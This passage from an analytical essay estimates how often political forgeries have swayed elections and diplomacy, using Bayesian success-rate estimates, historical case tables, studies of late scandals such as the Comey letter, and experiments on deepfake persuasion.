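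4. Cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% of the curve to get a 95% range. When *k* is zero, statisticians usually set the bottom of the range to zero. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.975, 0.5, 10.5) gives the top, 22%.

The 0.5s we add represent what we assume before seeing any cases. This is the Jeffreys prior, a standard choice meant to favour no particular share strongly. With so few cases, the choice matters. Adding 1 instead, which is also common, would raise the election estimate from 5% to 8%.

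A strict count may understate the effect of a few forgeries. The Morey letter probably decided California's five electors, though not the presidency. The "Canuck" letter may have started the collapse of Edmund Muskie's campaign, and the Niger documents may have influenced Congress more than the record shows. The following results count these three as decisive.

| Group | Decisive | Estimate | 95% range |
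|---|---|---|---|
| Elections, strict count | 0 of 10 | 5% | 0–22% |
| Elections, doubtful cases included | 2 of 10 | 23% | 4–50% |
| Diplomacy and war, strict count | 1 of 9 | 15% | 1–41% |
| Diplomacy and war, doubtful cases included | 2 of 9 | 25% | 5–54% |

According to *AI is Coming for the Past, too*, the Zinoviev letter scandal may have cost Labour the 1924 election. Counting the letter as decisive would raise the generous election estimate to 32%, but that is hard to defend because Labour lost by 13.5 points.

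The ranges are wide and overlap heavily, so the table can't show whether forgeries work better on governments than on voters. The strict figure is higher for diplomacy only because of the Belmonte letter. Recoding the letter as contributory, since Bolivia broke with Germany six months later anyway, would lower the estimate from 15% to 5%.

### Failures and successes that nobody recorded

These estimates suffer from selection bias, because the 19 cases are mostly famous ones. Some successful forgeries may also be missing, because the governments they fooled may never have found out.

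Let *u* be the number of failed forgeries missing from the table and *s* the number of decisive ones missing from it. The corrected rate is then:

(*k* + *s*) / (*n* + *u* + *s*)

Counting the missing failures would lower the success rate, because they would add only to the total, while counting the missing successes would raise it.

The Cold War lists give three possible values of *u* for diplomacy. The lowest is 24, the number of forgeries that American officials described individually in their reviews of 1982, 1983 and 1987. This is certainly too low, because it leaves out forgeries such as the threats signed "Ku Klux Klan" that African and Asian athletes received before the 1984 Los Angeles Olympics, which *KGB's Attempt at Political Forgery* attributes to the Soviets.

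A middle figure is 150, which follows from the International Communication Agency's estimate for 1945 to 1981.

The third answer uses a closer count over a shorter period. In *Psywar by Forgery*, a secret CIA study that the agency released in 1995, Fryxell found 32 cases of internationally distributed Soviet-bloc fakes between the start of 1957 and mid-1959. Eighteen appeared as facsimiles. In the other 14, newspapers or radio stations quoted a document without showing it, or merely alleged that one existed. Counting only the facsimiles gives about seven a year, twice the International Communication Agency's rate of three or four for that period. At that rate, forgers would have produced about 270 between 1945 and 1981.

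That pace varied. Fryxell found only two new forgeries between March 1959 and May 1960, when relations between the superpowers were improving, and then one a month between the failed Paris summit and the American election in November. The CIA also believed that the Soviets stopped for four years in the 1970s. But Fryxell left out forgeries meant for a single country, although West Germany had received many of them for years. Adding the 250 or so from Secondary Infektion to the 270 gives a high guess of about 520.

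Fryxell reported no case in which one of the 32 fakes changed a government's decision, even when the Soviets promoted the fake heavily. The most ambitious was a 1957 letter in which Nelson Rockefeller appeared to give President Eisenhower a plan to dominate the world through foreign aid. Officials counted more than 100 repetitions of this letter and a companion forgery, about 80% of them in Radio Moscow's worldwide broadcasts. The letter contained British spellings and badly translated German phrases, and the forger had typed it on a machine made in eastern Germany before the war.

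The best reason to think that some successes are missing from the record is that forgers sent many documents privately. In July 1957, for example, East German intelligence posted a letter to a senior French official. It appeared to be from Elim O'Shaughnessy, an American diplomat in Bonn, and recommended that Washington support German ultranationalists. That summer the French were already worried about a German extremist group, which East German intelligence had invented. Fryxell thought the letter was convincing enough to have damaged relations between France and the United States. It was identified as a forgery because the East Germans had used the same typewriter for other forgeries.

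Private swindlers may have influenced governments more than the KGB did. Managhan's *Trends in African Forgeries*, another article for CIA officers, describes con men who sold invented plots to nervous governments in the early 1970s. The Spaniard Luis Manuel Gonzalez Mata-Lledo gave Bolivia, which has no coast, documents about Cuban guerrillas who would sail from Guinea on Soviet ships to attack it. According to Managhan, Bolivia then declared its entire Soviet community unwelcome. In August 1973 a man calling himself Dr. G. H. D. Opal passed Guinea's president, Sekou Touré, documents about an assassination plot. Touré combined them with letters from exiles to allege a vast conspiracy, and Guinea broke off relations with Senegal and the Ivory Coast.

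Managhan gave no evidence that either government would have acted differently without the forgeries. Bolivia's president, Hugo Banzer, was an anti-communist general who had seized power in 1971 and would have welcomed a reason to remove the Soviets. Touré had feared invasion since a Portuguese-led raid on his capital in 1970. The forgeries might therefore have been only a contributing cause in both cases. But these cases are barely known and come from one short article about a handful of swindlers, so there are probably others like them.

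There are also reasons to think that *s* is small. Defectors from Soviet-bloc intelligence services described their forgery work in detail and had reason to boast about any major success. Officials who wanted money to fight Soviet propaganda also had reason to publicise forgeries that worked. According to a CIA memo, *Newsweek* quoted one CIA officer, Martin Portman, as saying that forgeries "are convincing a lot of people", but convincing people is easier than changing what a government does.

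The next table shows the corrected rate for diplomacy and war, starting from the strict count of one in nine.

| | No missing successes | 2 missing successes | 10 missing successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 missing failures | 3.0% | 8.6% | 25.6% |
| 150 missing failures | 0.6% | 1.9% | 6.5% |
| 520 missing failures | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

For example, with 150 missing failures and two missing successes, the rate is (1 + 2) / (9 + 150 + 2), or 1.9%. The top right figure is the least plausible, because historians would have to have missed ten successes while American officials caught nearly every failure. Without it, the rates based on these guesses range from one in 500 to about one in 12. The middle of the table, about 2%, is a reasonable estimate of the chance that a randomly chosen forgery by a state succeeded.

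The estimated success rate is higher for forgeries that influential people have accepted. Gatekeepers accepted eight of the nine forgeries in diplomacy and war, and one of those eight was decisive. The press also printed 11 of the 24 forgeries in the American reviews as genuine, and none changed a decision. Together that is one decisive forgery out of 19 accepted, for which the method above gives an estimate of 7.5%. A reasonable starting estimate is closer to 2% for a new fake on an obscure website and closer to 7.5% for one that a president has just quoted.

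There is less evidence on elections. At least 20 of Storm-1516's operations targeted elections, and none is known to have changed a result. Adding them as failures gives no successes in 30 cases, for an estimated success rate of 1.6% and a range of zero to 8%. If the record is missing two successes, the simple rate would rise to 2 in 32, or about 6%.

Any successful forgeries missing from the record are most likely from local elections, where a few dozen votes can decide the winner and historians are unlikely to investigate a forged leaflet. But failed forgeries in those elections are even less likely to be recorded, so nobody knows whether including all the missing cases would raise or lower the success rate.

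### What separates the forgeries that mattered

Seven of the 19 forgeries were decisive or contributory. The table below compares them with the 12 that had no visible effect or backfired. The row on margins covers only cases with a vote to measure, and the row on pretexts covers only the Cohen Plan and the nine cases in diplomacy and war.

| Condition | Decisive or contributory | No visible effect or backfired |
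|---|---|---|
| A gatekeeper accepted it, at least partly | 7 of 7 | 11 of 12 |
| The rebuttal window was two weeks or less | 6 of 7 | 2 of 12 |
| It clearly fitted existing beliefs | 6 of 7 | 7 of 12 |
| The margin was under three points | 0 of 3 | 5 of 6 |
| Evidence that others could check disproved it in time | 1 of 7 | 5 of 12 |
| The deciders wanted a pretext, at least partly | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 |

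Gatekeepers accepted nearly every forgery in the table, partly because of selection bias, so acceptance doesn't separate the two groups. Secondary Infektion's forgeries had no gatekeeper and reached almost nobody. Acceptance therefore looks close to necessary for a large effect, but it is far from sufficient.

Whether a forgery fit its audience's existing beliefs slightly helps distinguish the forgeries that changed the outcome from those that didn't. Sekou Touré gave an extreme example of the influence of such beliefs when he told the American ambassador in 1972, "Documents can be forged, but the information is true." A person who thinks that way won't change course when an expert exposes the document, but also needed little persuading before seeing it.

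The pattern in the row on margins follows from how the codes work, though it looks backwards because a close race ought to help a forger. For the same number of lost votes, a forgery is coded as contributory if the target lost in a landslide, decisive if the target lost very narrowly, and having no effect if the target won. The target won the office in four of the five elections with margins under three points, and Xavier Trias was the exception.

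The groups differ more in whether there was checkable evidence than in whether anyone denied the forgery. The Soviet government denounced the Zinoviev letter at once, as the history website Not Even Past notes, and Germany denied the forged map of South America, but British and American audiences did not trust those governments. Garfield's denial was more useful because readers could compare the handwriting. Trias, the Croatian politicians and the four American senators also had checkable evidence, in the form of a bank statement, a court hearing or genuine state papers.

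Some forgeries failed because the people who received them checked whether they were real or were shown evidence that they were fake. In 1986 a West German journalist with a forged speech by Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger asked American officials whether it was real. Officials in a Latin American country did the same with a forged memo from President Reagan, according to the US State Department. Jean-Bédel Bokassa of the Central African Republic threatened to break relations with the United States over documents about a plot to kill him, until technical analysis persuaded him that they were forged. The president of Sierra Leone calmed down after seeing two letters that the same swindler had written a week apart. In one the swindler claimed to work at the American embassy, and in the other at the Soviet embassy.

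Whether somebody with the power to act checked the document may explain more than any of the six conditions, as the Belmonte letter and the Niger documents suggest. None of the six measures this directly.

### Is timing what matters most?

The table gives some support to the common view that a forgery succeeds mainly because it appears too late to answer. The two groups differ most clearly in whether there was little time for a rebuttal.

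The difference is less solid than it looks. Moving the limit from two weeks to three would add the Brandi letter and the map of South America, changing the counts to six of seven against four of 12. The Cohen Plan counts as a short-window case because Brazil's Congress granted emergency powers within about a day. But President Vargas did not close Congress until 41 days after the announcement, and measuring to that date would reduce the six to five. The reasoning may also be circular, because it is easier to believe that a late forgery did damage when the target had no time to answer and then lost.

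No late forgery changed the winner of any election in the table. The Zinoviev letter and the Tydings photograph both appeared within five days of the vote, but the margins in those races were 13.5 and 7 points. Muskie won the primary in which the "Canuck" letter was meant to damage him. In most of the five closest races, there was more time to answer the forgery, from 11 days to seven months. The closest case to a late forgery in a very close race is the Morey letter in California, where the Democrats won by 94 votes. It is also the election forgery with the strongest case for having decided a result. This record therefore includes almost no test of the most dangerous combination, a late fake in a nearly tied race.

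In diplomacy, having time to rebut a forgery made little difference when decision-makers wanted a pretext, as they did in the Qatar and Niger cases. The Belmonte letter is a better example of a forger benefiting from a short response time, since Bolivia acted within days, but Germany denied the letter at once. An independent check might have mattered more than another month to respond.

A forgery can also be called well timed because it suits the news of the day. The US State Department noted that forgers often tied their work to current events, citing a fake Commerce Department memo that circulated just before the Versailles economic summit of June 1982. Yet there is no record that any newspaper used the memo.

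A better test came in 1958, when the Soviet embassy in London released a letter supposedly from an American pilot who threatened to drop an atomic bomb off the English coast. About three weeks earlier, a mechanic had crashed a stolen American bomber. Fryxell reported that newspapers throughout the Western world discussed the letter. Six days later the embassy released two more letters on the same theme, and the press virtually ignored them. The subject was just as topical, so the press probably ignored them because such letters were no longer new or because editors had become suspicious.

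Good timing therefore seems to help a forgery have some effect, but it does not decide the outcome alone. In an election, that effect can change the winner only if the margin is small enough. In diplomacy, the outcome depends more on whether decision-makers want to act and whether anyone independent checks the document first.

### What this count cannot establish

One person coded every case, already knowing how it ended. This is the comparison's main weakness, because a coder who knows that the target lost is tempted to describe the forgery as well timed or the response as poor. A sounder study would have two people rate the conditions separately, without knowing the outcomes, and report how often they disagreed.

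Nineteen cases are also too few to test six conditions at once, especially when several of the conditions occur together. The Cohen Plan and the Qatar hack, for instance, both had a short window and a government that wanted a pretext, so comparing the cases can't show which mattered more. The cases aren't fully independent either, since British Security Coordination made both of the 1941 forgeries and the United States accounts for five of the ten elections. Forgeries in Africa and most of Asia are especially likely to be missing, and they might have worked differently in countries with fewer independent newspapers or weaker ways of checking documents.

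Dvorak (2026) argued in *Political Scandals in Germany (2001–2023)* that research on scandals often relies on isolated, high-profile cases, which makes it hard to generalise, and published an open dataset to help fix this. Books about forgery also tend to focus on famous cases. O'Sullivan's *Fake* (2023), for example, covers the Donation of Constantine, the Protocols of the Elders of Zion and the Hitler Diaries. Readers can learn from such books how successful forgeries work, but not how often forgeries succeed.

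No published dataset seems to pair political forgeries from many countries with their outcomes. The closest things to systematic counts are lists by Fryxell, the American government, Graphika and VIGINUM of fakes made by particular states, but none covers domestic forgers or measures outcomes consistently. Dvorak's list of German scandals might be a starting point if someone identified which scandals relied on forged evidence and what happened to the accused politicians.

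## How many votes a late accusation can move

Case histories can't show how many votes a forgery moved, since other things moved votes too. Political scientists have had more success measuring the effects of similar shocks, such as genuine scandals and foreign interference, because these happen often enough to compare and occasionally reach some voters but come too late for others. Most of these shocks were not forgeries, but they suggest how large a shift a forger could hope for.

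Some of the studies measure vote share and others the margin, which changes by twice as much when voters switch sides.

### Campaign contact and troll accounts

To test whether campaign visits, phone calls, leaflets and advertisements persuade voters, researchers run field experiments in which they choose at random who receives them, then compare those voters with the ones who don't. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 such experiments and added nine of their own, which increased the statistical evidence on personal contact tenfold. The average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero in both the older and the new experiments.

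Campaign contact long before an election sometimes changed minds, but the effect faded. Working America, a group that canvasses for left-leaning candidates, ran early experiments to find out which voters were persuadable. *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reports that in one state, canvassing the voters identified this way produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than canvassing voters chosen by polling and intuition. Persuasion also worked better in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels. The audience for the "Canuck" letter, published before a 1972 primary, was therefore easier to persuade than the audience for the Zinoviev letter, published before a general election.

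A leaflet rarely tells people anything shocking, so a forgery might move more votes than these averages suggest. Russian troll accounts are a closer comparison because their operators posed as Americans. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues studied the accounts that a Russian company ran during the 2016 presidential campaign. According to *Exposure to Russian Twitter campaigns in 2016 presidential race* (2023), the polling firm YouGov interviewed nearly 1,500 Americans in April, in October and after the vote, and they let the researchers link their Twitter accounts to their answers.

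About 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and most of it fell on strong Republicans, who were unlikely to vote for Hillary Clinton anyway. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. A survey of this size could easily miss a shift of half a point, and it couldn't measure indirect effects, such as newspapers quoting the trolls. But it does rule out the idea that the accounts converted large numbers of the people who saw them.

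### Foreign interventions in elections

The political scientist Dov Levin collected every known case between 1946 and 2000 in which the United States or the Soviet Union, and later Russia, tried to help one side in another country's election. He found 117 interventions, which took place in about one in nine competitive national elections for the executive. The methods included secret campaign money, public threats to cut off aid, and "dirty tricks" such as leaking forged documents.

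*When the Great Power Gets a Vote* (Levin, 2016) compared the governing party's vote share in 698 elections in 121 countries, controlling for the party's previous result, economic growth, the number of parties and other influences. Intervention by a great power raised the vote share of the side it helped by about 3.2 percentage points on average, with a 95% range of roughly 0.8 to 5.6.

Open interventions raised the favored side's vote share by 5.4 points and secret ones by 2.3. Levin argues that this is because a great power can publicly promise or threaten far more than a local politician can, whereas a secret operation has to stay small enough to hide. In the Yugoslav election of 2000, for example, the United States promised to lift sanctions if Slobodan Milošević lost. Levin estimates in *Does foreign meddling in elections matter?* that without American help the opposition candidate would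 not have won outright in the first round.

Forgers work in secret, so the 2.3-point figure is more relevant to them, but its 95% range runs from about minus 0.5 to 5, so the true average could be zero. The gap between open and secret interventions is also not firmly established. The figure covers whole packages of help, most of which included money, and Levin gives no separate estimate for forged documents.

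Another difficulty is that great powers choose where to intervene. Levin expects them to pick close races, because a sure winner doesn't need help and a hopeless candidate isn't worth helping. To check whether they were just backing winners, Levin matched elections with and without an intervention on features such as economic growth, and still found an effect of 3.5 points. Matching helps, but it can't account for what an intelligence service knew and the dataset doesn't record. According to a review published by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), it is extremely difficult to separate the effects of meddling from other influences on voters, including in Levin's estimates.

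### What scandals cost candidates

Most successful forgeries work by creating a scandal, and American researchers have measured how much scandals reduce the vote share of members of Congress. According to The Journalist's Resource, Hamel and Miller found that House members involved in scandals had a vote share about four percentage points lower than that of similar members. In *Do Voters Discount Political Scandals over Time?*, which covers four decades, the average loss was five points.

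The London School of Economics (2013) published figures showing that scandal reduced incumbent senators' margins by 10.5 points, or about five points of vote share. Pew Research Center reported that incumbents' margins fell by about 12 points, or six points of vote share. Most of those incumbents still won, because their margins had averaged 33 points before the scandal.

These estimates probably overstate what a forgery can do. Many of the accusations were true, so the evidence grew and prosecutors or ethics committees often confirmed them. Partisanship may also have weakened the effect since the older elections in these samples. The political scientist Brandon Rottinghaus found that scandals sway fewer voters than they used to, because many partisans accept misconduct on their own side. However, members facing the worst accusations often retire, which leaves them out of the data and makes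 the average vote loss look smaller.

The best evidence on a late scandal comes from Germany. In March 2021, shortly before elections in two states, several members of parliament from the governing CDU/CSU were suspected of corruption in public procurement. Many people had already voted by post. In *Can individual MPs damage their party's brand?*, Leininger and Rudolph (2025) compared the trend in postal votes cast before the scandal with the trend in votes cast at polling stations after it. They estimate that the scandal reduced the party's vote share by four percentage points, even though one of the two states had no implicated member. The method assumes that the two kinds of vote would have moved in parallel without the scandal, which is a strong assumption for an election during the pandemic, when many more people than usual voted by post.

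### The Comey letter

On 28 October 2016, 11 days before the American presidential election, the FBI director, James Comey, told Congress in a letter that the bureau had found more emails that seemed relevant to its investigation of Hillary Clinton's private server. The letter was genuine and dominated the news, so it is a useful guide to how much a late accusation can achieve with the best possible backing.

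The analyst Nate Silver put Clinton's national lead over Donald Trump at 5.9 points on the morning of the Comey letter and 2.9 points a week later, as quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Evidence That the Comey Letter Threw the Election Is Overwhelming*. Silver thought the letter cut her margin by one to four points. Sam Wang of the Princeton Election Consortium estimated an immediate swing of four points, about half of which lasted, according to International Business Times' *Hillary Clinton would be president were it not for Comey email probe*.

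Both estimates depend on how large the lead was before the letter. *A 2016 Review*, an analysis in *The New York Times*, reports that Clinton didn't have a six-point lead in any of the 16 national surveys that began on or after 23 October and finished before the letter. Her lead may therefore have been shrinking already, for reasons such as undecided Republicans returning to their party. Researchers who described their work in the *Star Tribune* modelled national polls from July to the eve of the election, allowing for the economy, the debates and the volume of media coverage. They concluded that factors other than the letter explained most of the changes.

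*Leveraging an October Surprise to Estimate Coattail Effects* (McCrary 2025) used votes instead of polls. In 35 states people could vote early without an excuse before 28 October, so some voted before they could hear about the letter. McCrary compared how the vote had changed since 2012 in counties in most of these states and in counties where early voting started later or didn't exist. In the second group, where voters were better able to react to the letter, the change was 2 points worse for Clinton and 3.2 points better for Trump. Eight states were decided by less than 3.2 points.

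The result held up in several tests. McCrary repeated the comparison around the dates of two debates and the release of the *Access Hollywood* tape, in which Trump boasted of groping women, and found no similar effect. Comparing other pairs of elections also showed no such effect.

The size of the estimate is still a reason for doubt. The letter could affect the two groups of states differently only because some people in the early-voting states had voted before it came out. If those people were a quarter of all voters there, the letter would have had to raise Trump's share by about 13 points among everyone who voted after it to open a gap of 3.2 points between the two groups (3.2 / 0.25). No poll showed a change nearly that large. Some of the gap probably had another cause, such as the strong swing to Trump in the industrial Midwest, where several states had no early voting.

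McCrary's other results show how a late accusation can cost votes. In North Carolina, which publishes daily early-voting figures by party, registered Democrats' share of the early vote fell by 2.3 points after the letter, compared with the pattern in 2012. That suggests some stayed at home. McCrary also used a national survey, in which 10,307 people preferred Clinton before the letter and later voted on election day. Of these, 352 (3.4%) reported voting for Trump, though not all of them switched because of Comey.

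The evidence is consistent with anything from no effect to a shift of about three or four points in the margin. The University of Melbourne's *Former FBI director James Comey very likely caused Trump's win* calculates that a one-point shift would have been enough to decide the election, because Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than a point each.

### Why false accusations come late

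*When to Drop a Bombshell* (Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, 2017) presents a mathematical model of when a campaign releases damaging material about its opponent. The campaign knows whether the material would survive investigation. Voters don't, but they learn more between the release and election day. Releasing the material late leaves less time for anyone to expose a fake, but it also makes the accusation less credible, because a campaign with a fake would want to avoid scrutiny.

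A campaign with real material benefits from both credibility and scrutiny, so it releases the material as soon as it has it, while a campaign with a fake waits in order to limit scrutiny. Voters who understand this should trust a late accusation less, but they can't dismiss it altogether because some real scandals only come to light in the last weeks before an election.

In one of the paper's illustrations, applied here to a 100-day campaign, voters start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the candidate is unfit for office. If the candidate is unfit, any damaging material is real, and if the candidate is fit, it is fake. The opponent has a 63% chance of finding such material before the vote. Scrutiny would expose a fake released on the first day with a probability of 86%, and the risk of exposure is lower for fakes released closer to the election.

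In the solution, nobody releases a fake in the first 46 days, so voters believe any accusation made in that period. After that, the probability they assign to an accusation being real, on the day *t* when it appears, is:

*m*(*t*) = *m*(*T*) / [1 − *m*(*T*) × (e^(λ(*T* − *t*)) − 1)]

Here *T* is election day, λ is the rate at which scrutiny exposes fakes (0.02 a day), and *m*(*T*) is the belief on election day, which is 0.339. An accusation made on day 75 therefore starts with 43% credibility, and one made on day 100 starts with 34%.

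A fake released on day 75 has a 39% chance of exposure before the vote. If it survives, voters raise their estimate to 56%, because surviving scrutiny is evidence for the accusation. If it is exposed, their estimate falls to zero. The average is 34% (0.61 × 56% + 0.39 × 0%). Their estimate is also 34% if no accusation appears, because they take silence as a sign that there was nothing to find. On average, the forger gains nothing by releasing the fake instead of keeping quiet.

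Real voters don't make these calculations, and the model is mainly useful for showing what a forger needs. A late fake helps the forger only if voters are more trusting than they should be or the press treats it like a real story.

Gratton and colleagues tested the prediction about timing on scandals involving five American presidents who sought re-election between 1977 and 2008. They dated each scandal by its first mention in *The Washington Post* and classed it as real or fake according to what investigators and courts later established. Most of the fake scandals appeared in the three months before the election, while the real ones were spread over the whole term. If campaigns were only waiting for voters to pay attention, the real scandals should have come late too.

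However, there were only 15 scandals, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time over the whole term. The result is much stronger for the ten scandals in the final 60 weeks. A scandal also counted as fake if the accused were cleared, whether or not anybody had invented evidence. Holden (2020), in *Vital Signs*, gives the example of "Billygate", the claim in October 1980 that President Jimmy Carter's brother was an agent of Libya. Billy Carter had in fact taken money from the Libyan government.

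The forgeries in the earlier sections fit the prediction reasonably well. Of the ten that targeted elections or domestic power, five surfaced within 16 days of the vote they were meant to influence. But late forgeries may be easier to remember, which would exaggerate the pattern.

Voters forget scandals, which gives campaigns another reason to wait. *Do Voters Discount Political Scandals over Time?* reports that scandals reliably reduced an incumbent's vote only when they broke in the election year, except for moral scandals, which did damage whenever they broke during the term. A forger who releases a fake a year early risks having it exposed or forgotten before the vote.

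### From exposure to votes

A forgery has to reach voters, convince them and change what they do. Multiplying the shares gives the votes it moves:

votes moved = share who see it × share of those who believe it × share of believers who change their vote

Suppose 40% of voters see a fake, 30% of them believe it and 5% of the believers switch to the other candidate. Then 0.6% of voters switch (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.05). Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the fake overturns a lead of less than 1.2 points. If the same people stay at home instead, it overturns a lead of less than 0.6 points.

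The table adds a weaker and a stronger case. All the inputs are assumptions.

| Case | See it | Believe it | Believers who change | Votes moved | Lead overturned if they switch | Lead overturned if they stay home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake on an obscure website | 5% | 20% | 2% | 0.02% | 0.04 points | 0.02 points |
| Widely shared fake | 40% | 30% | 5% | 0.6% | 1.2 points | 0.6 points |
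| Front-page fake with official backing | 80% | 50% | 10% | 4% | 8 points | 4 points |

The strongest case moves as many votes as a typical congressional scandal, so it is close to the most a forgery could move. To move that many, nearly everyone would have to hear of the forgery, and half of them would have to believe it until the vote.

Even the middle case assumes a persuasive fake. Among 1,000 voters, 120 believe it and six switch. If 90 of the 120 already opposed the target, the other 30 are the target's own supporters, and one in five of them must switch. If a quarter of the electorate has already voted when the fake appears, it moves 0.45% of voters instead of 0.6%, enough to erase a lead of 0.9 points.

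The Morey letter would have had to win over roughly another 1% of New York's voters to reverse Garfield's two-point lead there in 1880, which is more than it would have moved in the middle case. In California, about 50 people switching was enough to change the result. The letter would have moved nearly 1,000 voters there in the middle case, so it could have decided the state with even a twentieth of that effect.

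The Conservatives led Labour by 13.5 points in 1924. To create that lead, the Zinoviev letter would have had to move 6.75% of voters directly from Labour to the Conservatives, 11 times the middle case of 0.6%. Even if everyone had seen the letter and half had believed it, more than one in eight believers would have had to switch. British elections are decided seat by seat, but a 0.6% shift could reverse only seats with margins under 1.2 points, and the Conservatives won 104 more seats than they needed for a majority.

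Levin calculated that moving three points of vote share from the winner to the loser would have changed the result in seven of the 14 American presidential elections from 1960 to 2012, if the shift had been similar in the deciding states. The three elections since then were also that close, but few fakes could shift the vote by three points.

Smaller shifts matter when they exceed the margin in the state that tipped the electoral college. The middle case would move that margin by 1.2 points if voters switch candidates and by 0.6 points if they stay at home. In the seven presidential elections from 2000 to 2024, the margin was under 1.2 points three times: in Florida in 2000 (0.01 points) and in Wisconsin in 2016 (0.8) and 2020 (0.6). Only Florida's was clearly under 0.6 points, because Wisconsin's in 2020 was just above it. By this measure, the middle case could have overturned three of the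 seven results through switching and one through abstention.

These shares are high because recent American presidential elections have been unusually close, and most elections elsewhere are probably less vulnerable. A fake can also change the winner only if it hurts the candidate who would otherwise have won. If forgers are equally likely to target either side, only half of the fakes in these close races could have done that.

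## Experiments on deepfakes, denials and AI persuasion

The estimates of how many votes a fake could move assumed that 20% to 50% of the people who see one believe it. Experiments can measure that share because researchers decide who sees the fake. Researchers can also present the same lie in several formats, which no historical case allows, to test whether AI adds anything to what a forger could already do with a typed page or a good mimic.

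### One scandal in four formats

The most direct comparison comes from Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*. They hired a professional impersonator of Elizabeth Warren, a senator who had sought the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination, to perform damaging remarks scripted in her style. They modelled the scripts on cases in which a microphone had caught a politician off guard, then used software to turn the performances into deepfakes.

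In autumn 2020 they showed a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans a mock Facebook feed of real stories about the Democratic candidates. Some people's feeds also included the fake scandal, as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a written report or a comedy skit with an obvious impersonator. Others saw a real attack ad against Warren, or nothing extra.

WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* reports that the video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%. Differences that small could easily be chance. An earlier version of the paper, quoted by Nieman Lab, gave 47%, 48% and 43%, and 30% for the skit. Nearly a third of people thought the skit, an open impersonation, was probably real, so some of the apparent belief in the other versions must be inattention or guesswork. By the earlier figures, the deepfake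 video fooled about 17 more people in every 100 than the skit did.

The earlier version also reported how people felt about Warren on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw the deepfake rated her 4.5 points lower than those who saw no fake, 2.9 points lower than those who read the text, and 2.6 points lower than those who heard the audio. The researchers treated the last two differences as no effect, because differences that large would arise by chance more than 5% of the time (6% and 9%). But 2.9 points is more than half of the 4.5-point drop, so the experiment can't rule out that video hurts much more than text. It gives good evidence that people don't believe video more, but much weaker evidence that video does no extra harm.

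### Damage to a politician's reputation

Later experiments suggest that fake videos may do more harm than fake text. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested fakes about sex, corruption and prejudice scandals on 2,085 people. The fake videos substantially damaged a politician's reputation, while the text-only versions did not. Videos made with conventional editing did about as much damage as deepfakes, so the harm came from the use of video and not from AI in particular.

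In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) showed 802 Austrians a social media post with one of four videos of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission: a genuine video, a genuine video with a misleading caption, a cheapfake or a deepfake. Viewers rated the cheapfake and the deepfake low in credibility, yet both left them with a false belief about her. Only the deepfake lowered their opinion of her. However, it was also the only version in which she stated the false claim outright, so the result may reflect what she appeared to say more than how the video was made.

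People can think less of a politician after watching a deepfake, even when they suspect the video is fake. The clearest evidence is an experiment by Michael Hameleers and colleagues, which Petrova (2026) describes in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*. In 2021 the researchers recruited more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands and surveyed them three times within a week. Americans saw either a genuine address or a deepfake in which Nancy Pelosi appeared to sympathise with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol. Dutch participants saw the moderate Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma either in a genuine address or in a deepfake giving an extreme speech against immigration.

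Both groups found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine videos, but their opinions of Pelosi and Buma still fell. Ratings fell most among supporters, as opponents already had low opinions of the politicians. The effect had mostly faded by the end of the week. Seeing the deepfake twice lowered Americans' opinions further but did not make the remarks more believable.

An effect on feelings may not carry over to votes. One experiment measured willingness to vote using homemade deepfakes of two Irish politicians, Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* reports that the 443 participants became less willing to vote for the politician they had seen, but the deepfakes did not consistently do more harm than the same story in plain text. With so few participants spread over three formats, the experiment could have detected only a large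 difference between formats.

Aiming a fake at particular voters may increase the damage. *Do Microtargeted Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* describes a deepfake of a Dutch politician that also lowered opinions of the politician's party among the people it was designed to offend. That group was much smaller than the researchers had expected.

These experiments suggest that a fake video can harm a politician more than a written lie does, although the results differ on how much more. They also suggest that an editor or an actor can produce much of the same effect without AI.

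### Telling current fakes from real recordings

Some of these results may be out of date because the fakes were poor. The videos of Pelosi and Buma used voice actors and had small visual glitches, which an attentive viewer could notice. Weikmann and colleagues point out that genuine videos usually seem more credible than deepfakes, but that high-quality deepfakes seem just as credible.

More recently, Amacher (2026) told 632 Americans that a study was about how people form opinions after watching short videos, without warning them that some clips might be synthetic. The synthetic videos changed opinions about as much as the real ones, and viewers rated the synthetic speakers as equally or more credible. No demographic group could reliably tell real and synthetic videos apart. A sample of this size could miss a modest difference in persuasion, but the credibility ratings give no sign that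 people discounted the synthetic speakers.

Still images are no easier to judge. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel's *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reviews earlier research and reports that people often do no better than chance with the latest AI images. One reason is that they rarely look closely. In one experiment it reviews, only 2% of participants used a systematic method, such as zooming in on details, without being prompted.

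The decline is smaller than it sounds, because people were never good at telling real clips from fake ones. In the second part of the Warren study, participants judged eight news clips, some real and some fake, and got 55% right, when guessing would have got 50%. Content helped them more than picture quality did, and an absurd script stays implausible even when better software removes the glitches. Only 21% spotted a deepfake in which Hillary Clinton made an unremarkable point about an opponent's tax plan, while 89% spotted one in which President Trump announced his resignation.

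A forger therefore faces a trade-off, since a remark bland enough to pass as genuine is unlikely to ruin anyone. But the Pelosi and Buma experiments show that even a clip that isn't credible can leave a bad impression of its target for a few days.

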